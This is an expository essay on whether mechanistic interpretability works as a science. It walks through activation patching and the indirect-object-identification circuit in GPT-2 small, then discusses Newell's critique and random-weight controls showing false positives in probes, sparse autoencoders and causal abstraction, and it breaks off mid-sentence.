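# Has Mechanistic Interpretability Become a Science? Small Hypothesis Tests and Systematic, Automated Experiments

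## What does an interpretability experiment look like?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a trained neural network's internal computations to learn how they produce its behaviour. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the rules that the trained network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. People want to close this gap for practical as well as scientific reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists goals that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal mechanisms, and predicting what a model will do in untested situations.

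Critics doubt that the field's experiments add up to reliable, cumulative knowledge. Their doubts are mostly about experiments in which researchers test a proposed explanation of one behaviour in one model.

A standard example uses the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most readers would complete it with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the model that produce this answer. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the completed sentence.

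### The parts of a language model

A language model contains two kinds of numbers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every text. Its activations are the numbers the model computes from a given text, so they differ from text to text and from word to word.

GPT-2 small does its computing in 12 layers, one after another. For each word of the text it keeps a running list of 768 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds something to it:

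list after a layer = list before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

(Strictly, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but each name in the example is a single token.)

An attention head moves information from one word to another. At each word, it divides a total weight of 1 among that word and the words before it, and it "attends to" the words that get the largest shares. It then blends the lists of numbers at those words, transforms the result, and adds it to the current word's list. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. A neuron works within one word. It computes a single number from that word's list and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the list.

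After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final word into a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because all the layers add to the same list, researchers can split a logit, to a good approximation, into the contributions of individual heads and neurons.

Heads, neurons and layers are components, meaning parts that researchers can study separately. Neurons are awkward to study because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that seem to represent something, such as a language or a topic. They usually work on the assumption that a feature is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The more strongly the feature is present, the larger the multiple of that list in the activations.

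A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions. Its first half converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one per direction, and its second half rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in those amounts. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the sum of the numbers. The second penalty drives most of the numbers to zero. The result is a large dictionary of candidate features, only a few of which are active on any one word. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it.

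A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one task together. The components may be attention heads, as in Wang and colleagues, or SAE features.

### Four common tests

Probing reads a network's activations without changing them. To find out whether the activations at the final "to" encode which name is repeated, a researcher would record them on many sentences of the same form and train a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the repeated name. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

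Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may depend on the component's usual activity. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they replaced an attention head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name the head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name.

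Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations because it is more selective. Ablating a component by setting it to zero removes all the information it carried, which might include the fact that the text is English, that a name should come next and that the name is Mary. By patching between two prompts that differ in only one respect, a researcher can change that respect and keep the others fixed.

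Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to push its output towards some content. A researcher could average the activations on sentences whose answer is "Mary", subtract the average on sentences whose answer is "John", and add the difference to the activations while the model reads new text. If "Mary" becomes more probable, the direction has the expected effect.

### Patching one attention head

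The work usually begins with a guess. For this task, the model has to favour the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice, and TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library of interpretability tools, suggests two ways it might do so. The model might bring both names to the final "to", where a layer of neurons deletes the duplicate. Or a signal from earlier in the network might stop an attention head at the final "to" from attending to John, so that the head attends to the other name and copies it.

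If neurons do the deleting, they should contribute most of the gap between the Mary and John logits. If a head does the copying, most of the gap should come from attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the gap comes from the heads, and two heads in the tenth layer contribute much of it. Both attend from the final word to the indirect object, so the researcher picks one and proposes that it copies the name Mary.

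To test this, the researcher builds a counterfactual prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed, so the right answer is now John. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researcher saves the head's output. In the counterfactual run, the model reads the altered prompt. In the patched run, the model reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the saved one and lets the later layers compute as usual.

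The researcher scores each run by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels the effect of any component that raises every name equally, leaving only effects on the choice between these two. A logit difference of 3.0 means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". The numbers below are invented.

| Run | End of the prompt | Output of the chosen head | Logit difference |
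|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "John gave a drink to" | its own | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | "Mary gave a drink to" | its own | −3.0 |
| Patched | "Mary gave a drink to" | taken from the clean run | 1.5 |

To compare heads and prompts, researchers put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

With the invented numbers, the effect is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall outside that range; a negative score means the patch pushed the output further towards "John". In this example, patching a single head moved the output three quarters of the way back to "Mary", even though the prompt calls for "John". The real averages over the tutorial's eight prompts are 3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the counterfactual run. A real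 head would probably score well below 0.75, since several heads in GPT-2 small do the same job. The researcher repeats the patch for each of the other 143 heads to see whether the chosen one stands out.

The direction of the patch determines what the experiment tests. Patching clean activity into the counterfactual run tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching counterfactual activity into the clean run tests whether the model needs the head to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the two tests can disagree. If a later component produces the answer only when heads A and B both contribute, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring A alone brings the answer back, and corrupting A alone has no effect on it.

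The choice of counterfactual also affects which heads an experiment detects. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" traces information about which person is repeated, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence traces where the model handles the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they changed the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. When they changed the two names at the start, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

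A high score shows that the head's output carries the difference between the two prompts. Researchers follow it with further tests because the score doesn't establish how the head got that information or whether "copying" is the right description. They disagree about how much even a series of such tests proves.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied the question across the whole model. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The team then worked backwards from the output using a refinement of activation patching they called path patching, which changes what one head sends along chosen paths without changing its other effects.

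Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the output. Their attention from the final word to the indirect object averaged 0.59. The team guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this outside the original sentences, the team computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three heads name mover heads.

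To find what keeps the name movers from attending to "John", the team patched the paths leading into them and found four heads that attend from the final word to the second "John". When the team replaced the signals from these four heads, the name movers shifted some of their attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The team therefore called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal has the greater effect.

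The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that act at the second "John". Two duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the word has occurred before. Two induction heads supply similar information indirectly. Earlier work had shown that induction heads continue repeated sequences. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, such a head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next word. In the example sentence, the two induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the repeated name. The team had not expected to find induction heads in this role.

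The full explanation covers 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the negative name mover heads, consistently lowers the model's preference for the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The team found another class, which it named backup name mover heads, when it ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads had begun to supply the name instead.

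To test the explanation, the team ablated everything outside the circuit, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the explanation is good, performance should drop equally in both. The drops were nearly equal for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the 3.56 logit difference that the circuit was meant to explain. The team reported this failure and left the role of the neurons for later work.

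The circuit did yield a prediction. If the model finds its answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. When the team inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have found these trick sentences without knowing the circuit.

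Later papers use the 2022 analysis as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same task and the same small model, partly because there is existing literature to compare against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent redo part of the 2022 analysis.

### The common pattern

Sharkey and colleagues describe such work as taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. In practice, researchers usually choose a behaviour, guess a mechanism, test it and publish. A small hypothesis test like this checks one proposed explanation, usually in one model, on a case the researcher picked. In systematic experimentation, researchers instead set a rule for which components, inputs and models to include, and run the experiments on all of them.

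## What is wrong with testing one small hypothesis at a time?

Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, made a version of this criticism about psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). Commenting on the papers of a symposium, he called them some of the best work in the field but doubted that they would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

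### Newell's complaint

Newell thought that phenomena and either/or questions drove the experiments of his day. When researchers discovered a phenomenon, they ran many studies to find out what it depended on. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena, from the moon illusion to the perception of chess positions. He also listed 24 either/or questions, such as whether people have one memory store or two, and whether they search memory one item at a time or all at once.

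The title refers to a parlour game in which a player identifies an unknown object by asking yes/no questions. If every answer is reliable and halves the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can pick out one object among 2²⁰, or about a million. Newell objected that psychologists never got reliable answers. For example, when people hear two streams of items at once, one in each ear, they find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. In 1958 Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers followed, and in 1972 Wingfield and Byrnes proposed instead that the items fade from memory at a steady rate. Newell declined to judge who was right, but was confident that the new paper would not settle the matter.

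Newell gave two reasons for the failure. The first was that the same person can do the same task by different methods. His rule was "Never average over methods". If each person learns a word in a single jump, but at a different moment, the average over many people rises smoothly, and learning looks gradual even though nobody learned gradually. The second reason was that psychologists lacked what he called the control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. They would need it to know which method a person used. Without it, someone can always propose another sequence of steps that fits the data.

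The other reason was that researchers didn't combine their results. They kept only a one-line summary of each experiment, usually which side of an either/or question it favoured, and dropped the details that would show whether two experiments agreed. A researcher could therefore use a single new result to challenge one part of a theory without explaining the rest. Newell thought that a challenger should have to account for a substantial part of the existing results.

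He admitted that this was a caricature. He thought the phenomena were real and hoped their number would double in ten years. At the end, he conceded that the game might still work out by his retirement in 1992.

### How far the analogy with networks goes

Newell wrote about people, so applying his argument to neural networks is an analogy. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related critique of interpretability, but it draws on neuroscience and doesn't cite Newell.

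The analogy is weakest on access to the system being studied. Newell compared the study of the mind to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of programs whose code nobody can see. Interpretability researchers, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can intervene anywhere in the network. They also know the order of operations, since the layers always run in the same sequence. The paper treats it as a paradox that such complete low-level knowledge doesn't readily let them predict and control what the network does.

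The problem of mixed methods does carry over. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which a single small network seemed to run two different algorithms for the same task at once. Averaging over prompts can hide this kind of mixture. Suppose a model relies on head A for half of the prompts and on head B for the other half. Patching head A has an effect of 0.8 on the first half and 0 on the second, and patching head B has the reverse effects. Each head then averages 0.4 over all prompts, and a researcher who looks only at the averages will wrongly conclude that the model uses both heads on every prompt.

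Either/or questions can also mislead. Ablating GPT-2 small's name mover heads barely lowers the logit difference, which suggests that the model doesn't need them to find the indirect object. Wang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that these heads normally supply the name. Both can be true because backup heads take over after the ablation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads that could make up a circuit. If each head's role were independent of the others, 144 yes/no questions would be enough to find the right set, but the backup heads show that the roles are not independent.

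### What Newell's remedies would mean for a network

Newell suggested that psychologists build complete processing models, meaning models that carry out the experimental task. The flow diagrams in some of the symposium papers left too much unspecified to run.

A neural network is already a complete processing model of itself, but running it doesn't show how it performs the task. The useful version of the remedy would be a simpler procedure that a person can follow, which gives the same answers as the network, makes the same mistakes, and changes in the same way when someone alters the corresponding part. The indirect object identification circuit partly meets this standard. It can be run, but it uses the network's own heads. Wang and colleagues didn't replace each head with a written rule, such as "copy the name with the most attention", and run the rules instead, so their descriptions of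 the heads could be wrong even where the heads give the right answer.

His second suggestion was to choose one complex task and design every experiment to fit into an account of it. Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis came close. It modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. The model had half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time needed to move a number into memory. Dansereau measured these in separate small studies rather than adjusting them to make the model fit the total times, so the model would fail if the studies did not agree with each other.

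An interpretability researcher could do something similar by measuring the contributions of individual heads in separate experiments, and then using those measurements to predict the model's output on new prompts with nothing left to adjust. Vilas and colleagues choose factual recall as their example of a task. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The model receives the first two and has to supply the third. They then write out a candidate algorithm:

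1. Raise the scores of attributes associated with the subject.
2. Do the same for the relation, and for the subject and relation together.
3. Add up the evidence and output the attribute with the highest score.

Researchers need to propose a component that could carry out each step of factual recall, then test each proposal with an experiment. Factual recall is still a much smaller task than chess, which Newell had in mind, but the experiments at least contribute to a single account of the task.

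Newell's remaining proposal was to keep the many small tasks and build a single program that performs all of them, including reading the instructions. A language model is already such a program, so again it is the explanation that must cover all the tasks. A researcher who assigns an attention head a role in one task would have to say whether it keeps that role in others. This is worth doing because, for example, an account of induction heads based only on repeated sequences would have missed their role in indirect object identification.

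### One model, one checkpoint

Interpretability researchers tend to study behaviours that their methods can handle. Vilas and colleagues observe that studies that start from a network's parts begin with small problems in small networks, because the available tools work there. They add that most of these studies assume, without guarantees, that the approach will scale. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues defend the goal of fully interpreting networks but concede that most work so far had been on small or toy models, while the leading models were growing much faster.

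That complaint has weakened, since researchers have now found interpretable mechanisms in large models too, but the choice of behaviour remains a problem. Indirect object identification has a single correct answer of one word, and a researcher can score it by taking the difference between two logits. There is no comparably simple score for whether a model's reasoning is dangerous, which is one of the things people most want to learn from interpretability.

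Davies and Khakzar add that, to their knowledge, for every circuit found in a real language model by 2024, researchers had to specify the full algorithm beforehand. This seems too strong. Wang and colleagues began with a task and a guess, but their circuit included heads they hadn't been looking for. It is more convincing to say that someone who searches for a particular algorithm is less likely to notice parts that don't fit it.

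The most direct criticism comes from a position paper on how training shapes networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post*," write that most circuit analyses cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, at an earlier checkpoint, or in a copy of the model trained from a different random seed. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.)

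According to Biderman and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes and checkpoints, and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed the same while the individual components involved changed considerably. Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the attention heads that do most to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, and found that the layers containing these heads varied with the random seed. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about what one particular neuron does is usually at the wrong level of description. In other experiments, even the high-level mechanism varied between models, and the models then behaved differently on unusual inputs. A researcher who studies only one model can't tell whether other models share its high-level mechanism.

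It is also unclear what counts as finding the same mechanism twice. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding this and proposes five kinds of correspondence. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a name mover head.

| Correspondence | What a researcher would check in a second model |
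|---|---|
| Functional | Does some head copy the name it attends to? |
| Developmental | Does that head appear at a similar point in training? |
| Positional | Is it in a similar layer, counted absolutely or as a share of the depth? |
| Relational | Does it receive signals from heads like the S-inhibition heads? |
| Configurational | Do its weights have a similar structure? |

A finding can carry over in one respect but not another. In the word-sense experiment, for example, the function stayed the same when the seed changed, but the position didn't.

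Biderman and colleagues also object that most of the field's work is descriptive: it shows what a finished model computes, but not why training produced that computation. Their main example of success is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, as the model gets better at using information from earlier in its text. Later studies found that this ability can fade as training continues, and that models depend less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised. Researchers now understand the link between the heads and the ability better because they tested it at different times and in different settings.

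This is a good argument for studying training, but not a strong argument that descriptions of finished models are unscientific. Physiologists can find out how a heart pumps blood without knowing how hearts evolved. They need that history when they want to predict which features of one heart will also appear in others.

### Is it a problem that the field is qualitative?

In a second position paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set a different standard. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

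Simon and colleagues don't mean this as a dismissal. Meaning is hard to put into equations. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs from pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. They would like interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics to be its physics. Learning mechanics could then examine assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as that features are directions, or that a mechanism sits in a particular subset of components. A researcher who patches one head at a time takes the second assumption for granted.

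Qualitative results can still accumulate, as they often have in biology, but Newell's worry about one-line summaries applies to them. "This head copies names" and "that head suppresses them" are both useful descriptions, but we can't add them together to see whether they account for the whole logit difference.

### The opposite complaint

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) of Facebook AI Research argued that the field tested too few hypotheses and relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. The paper came before most of the work on circuits in language models.

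One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using the network. The maps looked sensible because people also find edges important.

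Another example was the neuron that responds mainly to one class of image, which seemed a natural place to start because it is easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need such neurons by adding a training penalty that discouraged this specialisation. The networks still worked with few specialised neurons, and some performed better. Biderman and colleagues cite later work by Ranadive and colleagues (2023) that explains these neurons as a leftover from early training.

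Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a bad hypothesis into a good one in stages. They begin with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist. This could be false, but finding such neurons wouldn't show that they matter. The next version predicts that if the network needs these neurons, ablating them will lower its accuracy.

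A hypothesis becomes narrower at almost every stage of refinement. The strongest version predicts where performance will drop and by how much. For example, ablating a neuron that responds to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. The strongest version also includes a rival explanation, such as that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

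In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) argued for sharp tests in science generally. He credited them for the much faster progress of some fields, such as molecular biology and high-energy physics. Researchers there would list several explanations, devise an experiment whose every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with whatever remained. For example, after DNA was found to have two strands, researchers still didn't know whether the strands separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl showed experimentally that they do.

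Platt also defended simple systems. At a conference in 1958, a cell biologist complained that people who worked on isolated chains of DNA were not doing science. Platt replied that many of the recent triumphs had come from such systems. He was more critical of small studies that exclude no hypotheses. Scientists like to say that these studies add a brick to the temple of science, he wrote, but most of the bricks "just lie around the brickyard".

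His article had a wide following, but *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, a later commentary, notes that it also drew severe criticism for idealising the fields he held up as models. The method is also limited because an experiment can only exclude explanations that someone has thought of.

This may be why Platt and Newell judged nearly the same approach so differently. At the 1958 conference, the physicist Leo Szilard said there were only about five ways cells could make proteins. With a list that short, ruling out each one is real progress. Newell wanted psychologists to have such a list too, and hoped a theory of the mind's fixed structure would let them work out the few methods a person could use for a task. They had no such theory, so someone could always add another method.

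Interpretability is somewhere in between. The design of a language model rules out some hypotheses, such as that a neuron fetches a name from another word. The two initial guesses about indirect object identification formed a short list of the kind Platt recommended, and a single measurement favoured one of them. But no one has a complete list of the roles a head could play. Wang and colleagues could only speculate, for example, about why a model would have negative name mover heads.

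### Three separate charges

Critics often treat three complaints as one: that the hypotheses are too small, that the results don't accumulate, and that nobody really tests the hypotheses. Each complaint has different evidence behind it and needs a different solution.

The arguments above give little support to the first. Newell wanted more phenomena, Platt's best examples were narrow questions about simple systems, and the grandest hypothesis in Leavitt and Morcos was the one nobody could test. Bigger hypotheses could easily make things worse. The real problem is how researchers choose what to study. If they pick the behaviours that are easiest to explain, their successes are weak evidence about the rest of what a network does. They could fix that by choosing cases differently and keeping the hypotheses small.

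The best-supported criticism is that results don't accumulate. In many cases researchers don't know whether a finding holds in the next model, and even findings about the same model may not fit together. Vilas and colleagues give an example from factual recall. Researchers had located layers in a GPT model that carry factual information. Later experiments by Hase and colleagues showed that, contrary to the natural expectation, changing such layers isn't necessarily an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original explanation covered where the information was but not the steps by which the model used it.

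This criticism can be overstated, for two reasons. First, Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks learn similar representations, which become more similar as models get larger and better. If so, results from one model may apply to others more often than Biderman and colleagues fear, although the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Second, small results have sometimes accumulated, as in the work on induction heads and, according to Vilas and colleagues, in the gradual refinement of explanations of factual recall. In both cases, researchers kept studying the same mechanism or task. So the criticism applies much more to how researchers choose and connect their experiments than to small experiments themselves.

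Not all studies really test their hypotheses. Many saliency methods failed a basic check. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, ran several experiments that could have counted against their hypothesis, and reported the one that did. Vilas and colleagues propose a useful standard, based on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test: if the proposed mechanism were absent, how likely would the experiment be to show it?

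How much a passed test supports an explanation depends on how often wrong explanations also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that correct explanations pass 90% of the time. If wrong explanations pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to only 60%. If they pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to about 95%. You can't tell from a patching score how often wrong explanations pass. To find out, researchers have to run the test on explanations known to be wrong, or on networks where the mechanism can't exist.

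## How often do small tests mislead?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues tested a brain-imaging method on a dead salmon, which had no brain activity to find. They put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict which situations were emotional.

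A brain scan covers thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the usual threshold, about 1 in 20 tests comes out positive by chance, so 10,000 tests would produce about 500 false positives. Bennett's analysis had not corrected for the number of tests.

### A network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The team gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing about language, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. They averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, searched every layer for patterns that correlated with the label, and found some. A simple probe also predicted the label better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen in training.

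The team deliberately did not correct the correlations for multiple tests, and doesn't expect them to remain significant after a correction. Someone who checks 50 patterns in each of 12 layers runs 600 tests, and at a 5% significance threshold, about 30 of them will pass by chance.

The probe is harder to dismiss, because a random network does contain information about its input. It converts each word into a list of random numbers, but the same word always gets the same list. The average over a sentence therefore keeps traces of its words, and a probe can learn from the labels that "awful" usually goes with a negative review, even if the network has no mechanism for judging sentiment. A successful probe would correctly show that the information is present, but not that training put it there.

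To separate the two, the team trained probes on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, this time using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did statistically distinguishably better or worse than probes on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

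The trained model did better in a third experiment. The team used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial lists of numbers for the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers scored clearly higher than the random ones. So a result can pass this control, and the team proposes making such comparisons a routine statistical test.

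Researchers have to choose controls carefully. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, and compares them with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It also considers a control that takes less computation, which shuffles the values of a concept across points in space and time. Every concept in the study passed this control easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even a random network's activity has.

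Small samples cause another kind of false positive. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that when there are few examples and each has many numbers, pure noise can score above zero on standard measures of how well a network represents known quantities. With 300 examples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 1/√300, or 0.06, in either direction. If a researcher compares one quantity with 768 unrelated ones, the largest correlation will be close to 0.2. Using more examples reduces this problem, and so does testing on examples the researcher held back.

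### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often score an SAE by how well a language model can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores would drop if the network had random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

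They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts on which it was active. Given only that description and new texts with some words marked, the language model had to judge whether the feature was active on the marked words. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

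Although the scores were similar, the features differed. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few specific words, in both early and late layers. Features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A description such as "active on the word 'bank'" can be accurate and earn a high score even if the network has learned nothing about banks. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may be correctly describing the little that a random network does, but that does not make the score evidence of learned computation.

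SAEs have done better under the same control in other studies. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer, four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. An SAE can therefore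 reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions they were built from.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. For detecting known concepts with single features, the random versions scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. For using features to edit what the model knew, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

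One of the three versions was only partly random, since its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started. It could still have learned something real, so its good scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than a fully random version's would be. But the results undermine any argument that good scores on these benchmarks show an SAE has found a model's true features.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

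Probes and SAE scores mostly depend on reading activations, so experiments that intervene in the network might seem less likely to mislead. Causal abstraction is a demanding method of this kind. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network's activity, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network.

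For indirect object identification, the algorithm needs one inner variable, which records the order of the names. "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, and "Mary and John ... Mary gave a drink to" has the order ABAB. If a researcher has found the part of the network's activity that represents this variable, copying that part from a run on the ABAB sentence into a run on the ABBA sentence should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

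To find the right part, researchers train an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations as a new set of numbers and assigns some of them to the variable. They usually restrict the map to a linear function, such as a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network as the map instead. This map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

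This is possible because a random network of this type loses almost no information about its input. A powerful enough map, rather than the network, can therefore implement the algorithm. It can recover the names and their order, work out the answer, and write back activations that make the later layers produce it.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that an unrestricted map can match any suitable algorithm to any network that solves the task, provided that no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from some activity in each layer, and a few other conditions hold. The proof doesn't cover the random models, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments show that a map can succeed with them too.

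Two controls expose the problem. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, accuracy collapsed. When the team restricted the map to linear functions, it came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy during the model's training roughly followed the model's own ability. Since most published work uses linear maps, the general proof undermines less of it than it might seem to. But that work still assumes linear maps are preferable, which Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify. They also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

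### Two routes to one answer

A trained network usually has a mechanism to find, but an experiment may not determine which one it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, which reaches it through both A and B.

When two components, A and B, can each produce a network's behaviour alone, as with Heimersheim and Nanda's two heads, removing either one changes nothing. A researcher who ablates one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for a circuit will find that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and a colleague who starts elsewhere will find the same for B. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are equally simple.

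This is a failure of identifiability, the property that the possible observations single out one explanation. Running the network on more inputs wouldn't help, since all three circuits (A, B, and both together) predict the same outputs. A different experiment would. The researcher can force a component to 1 while the input is 0:

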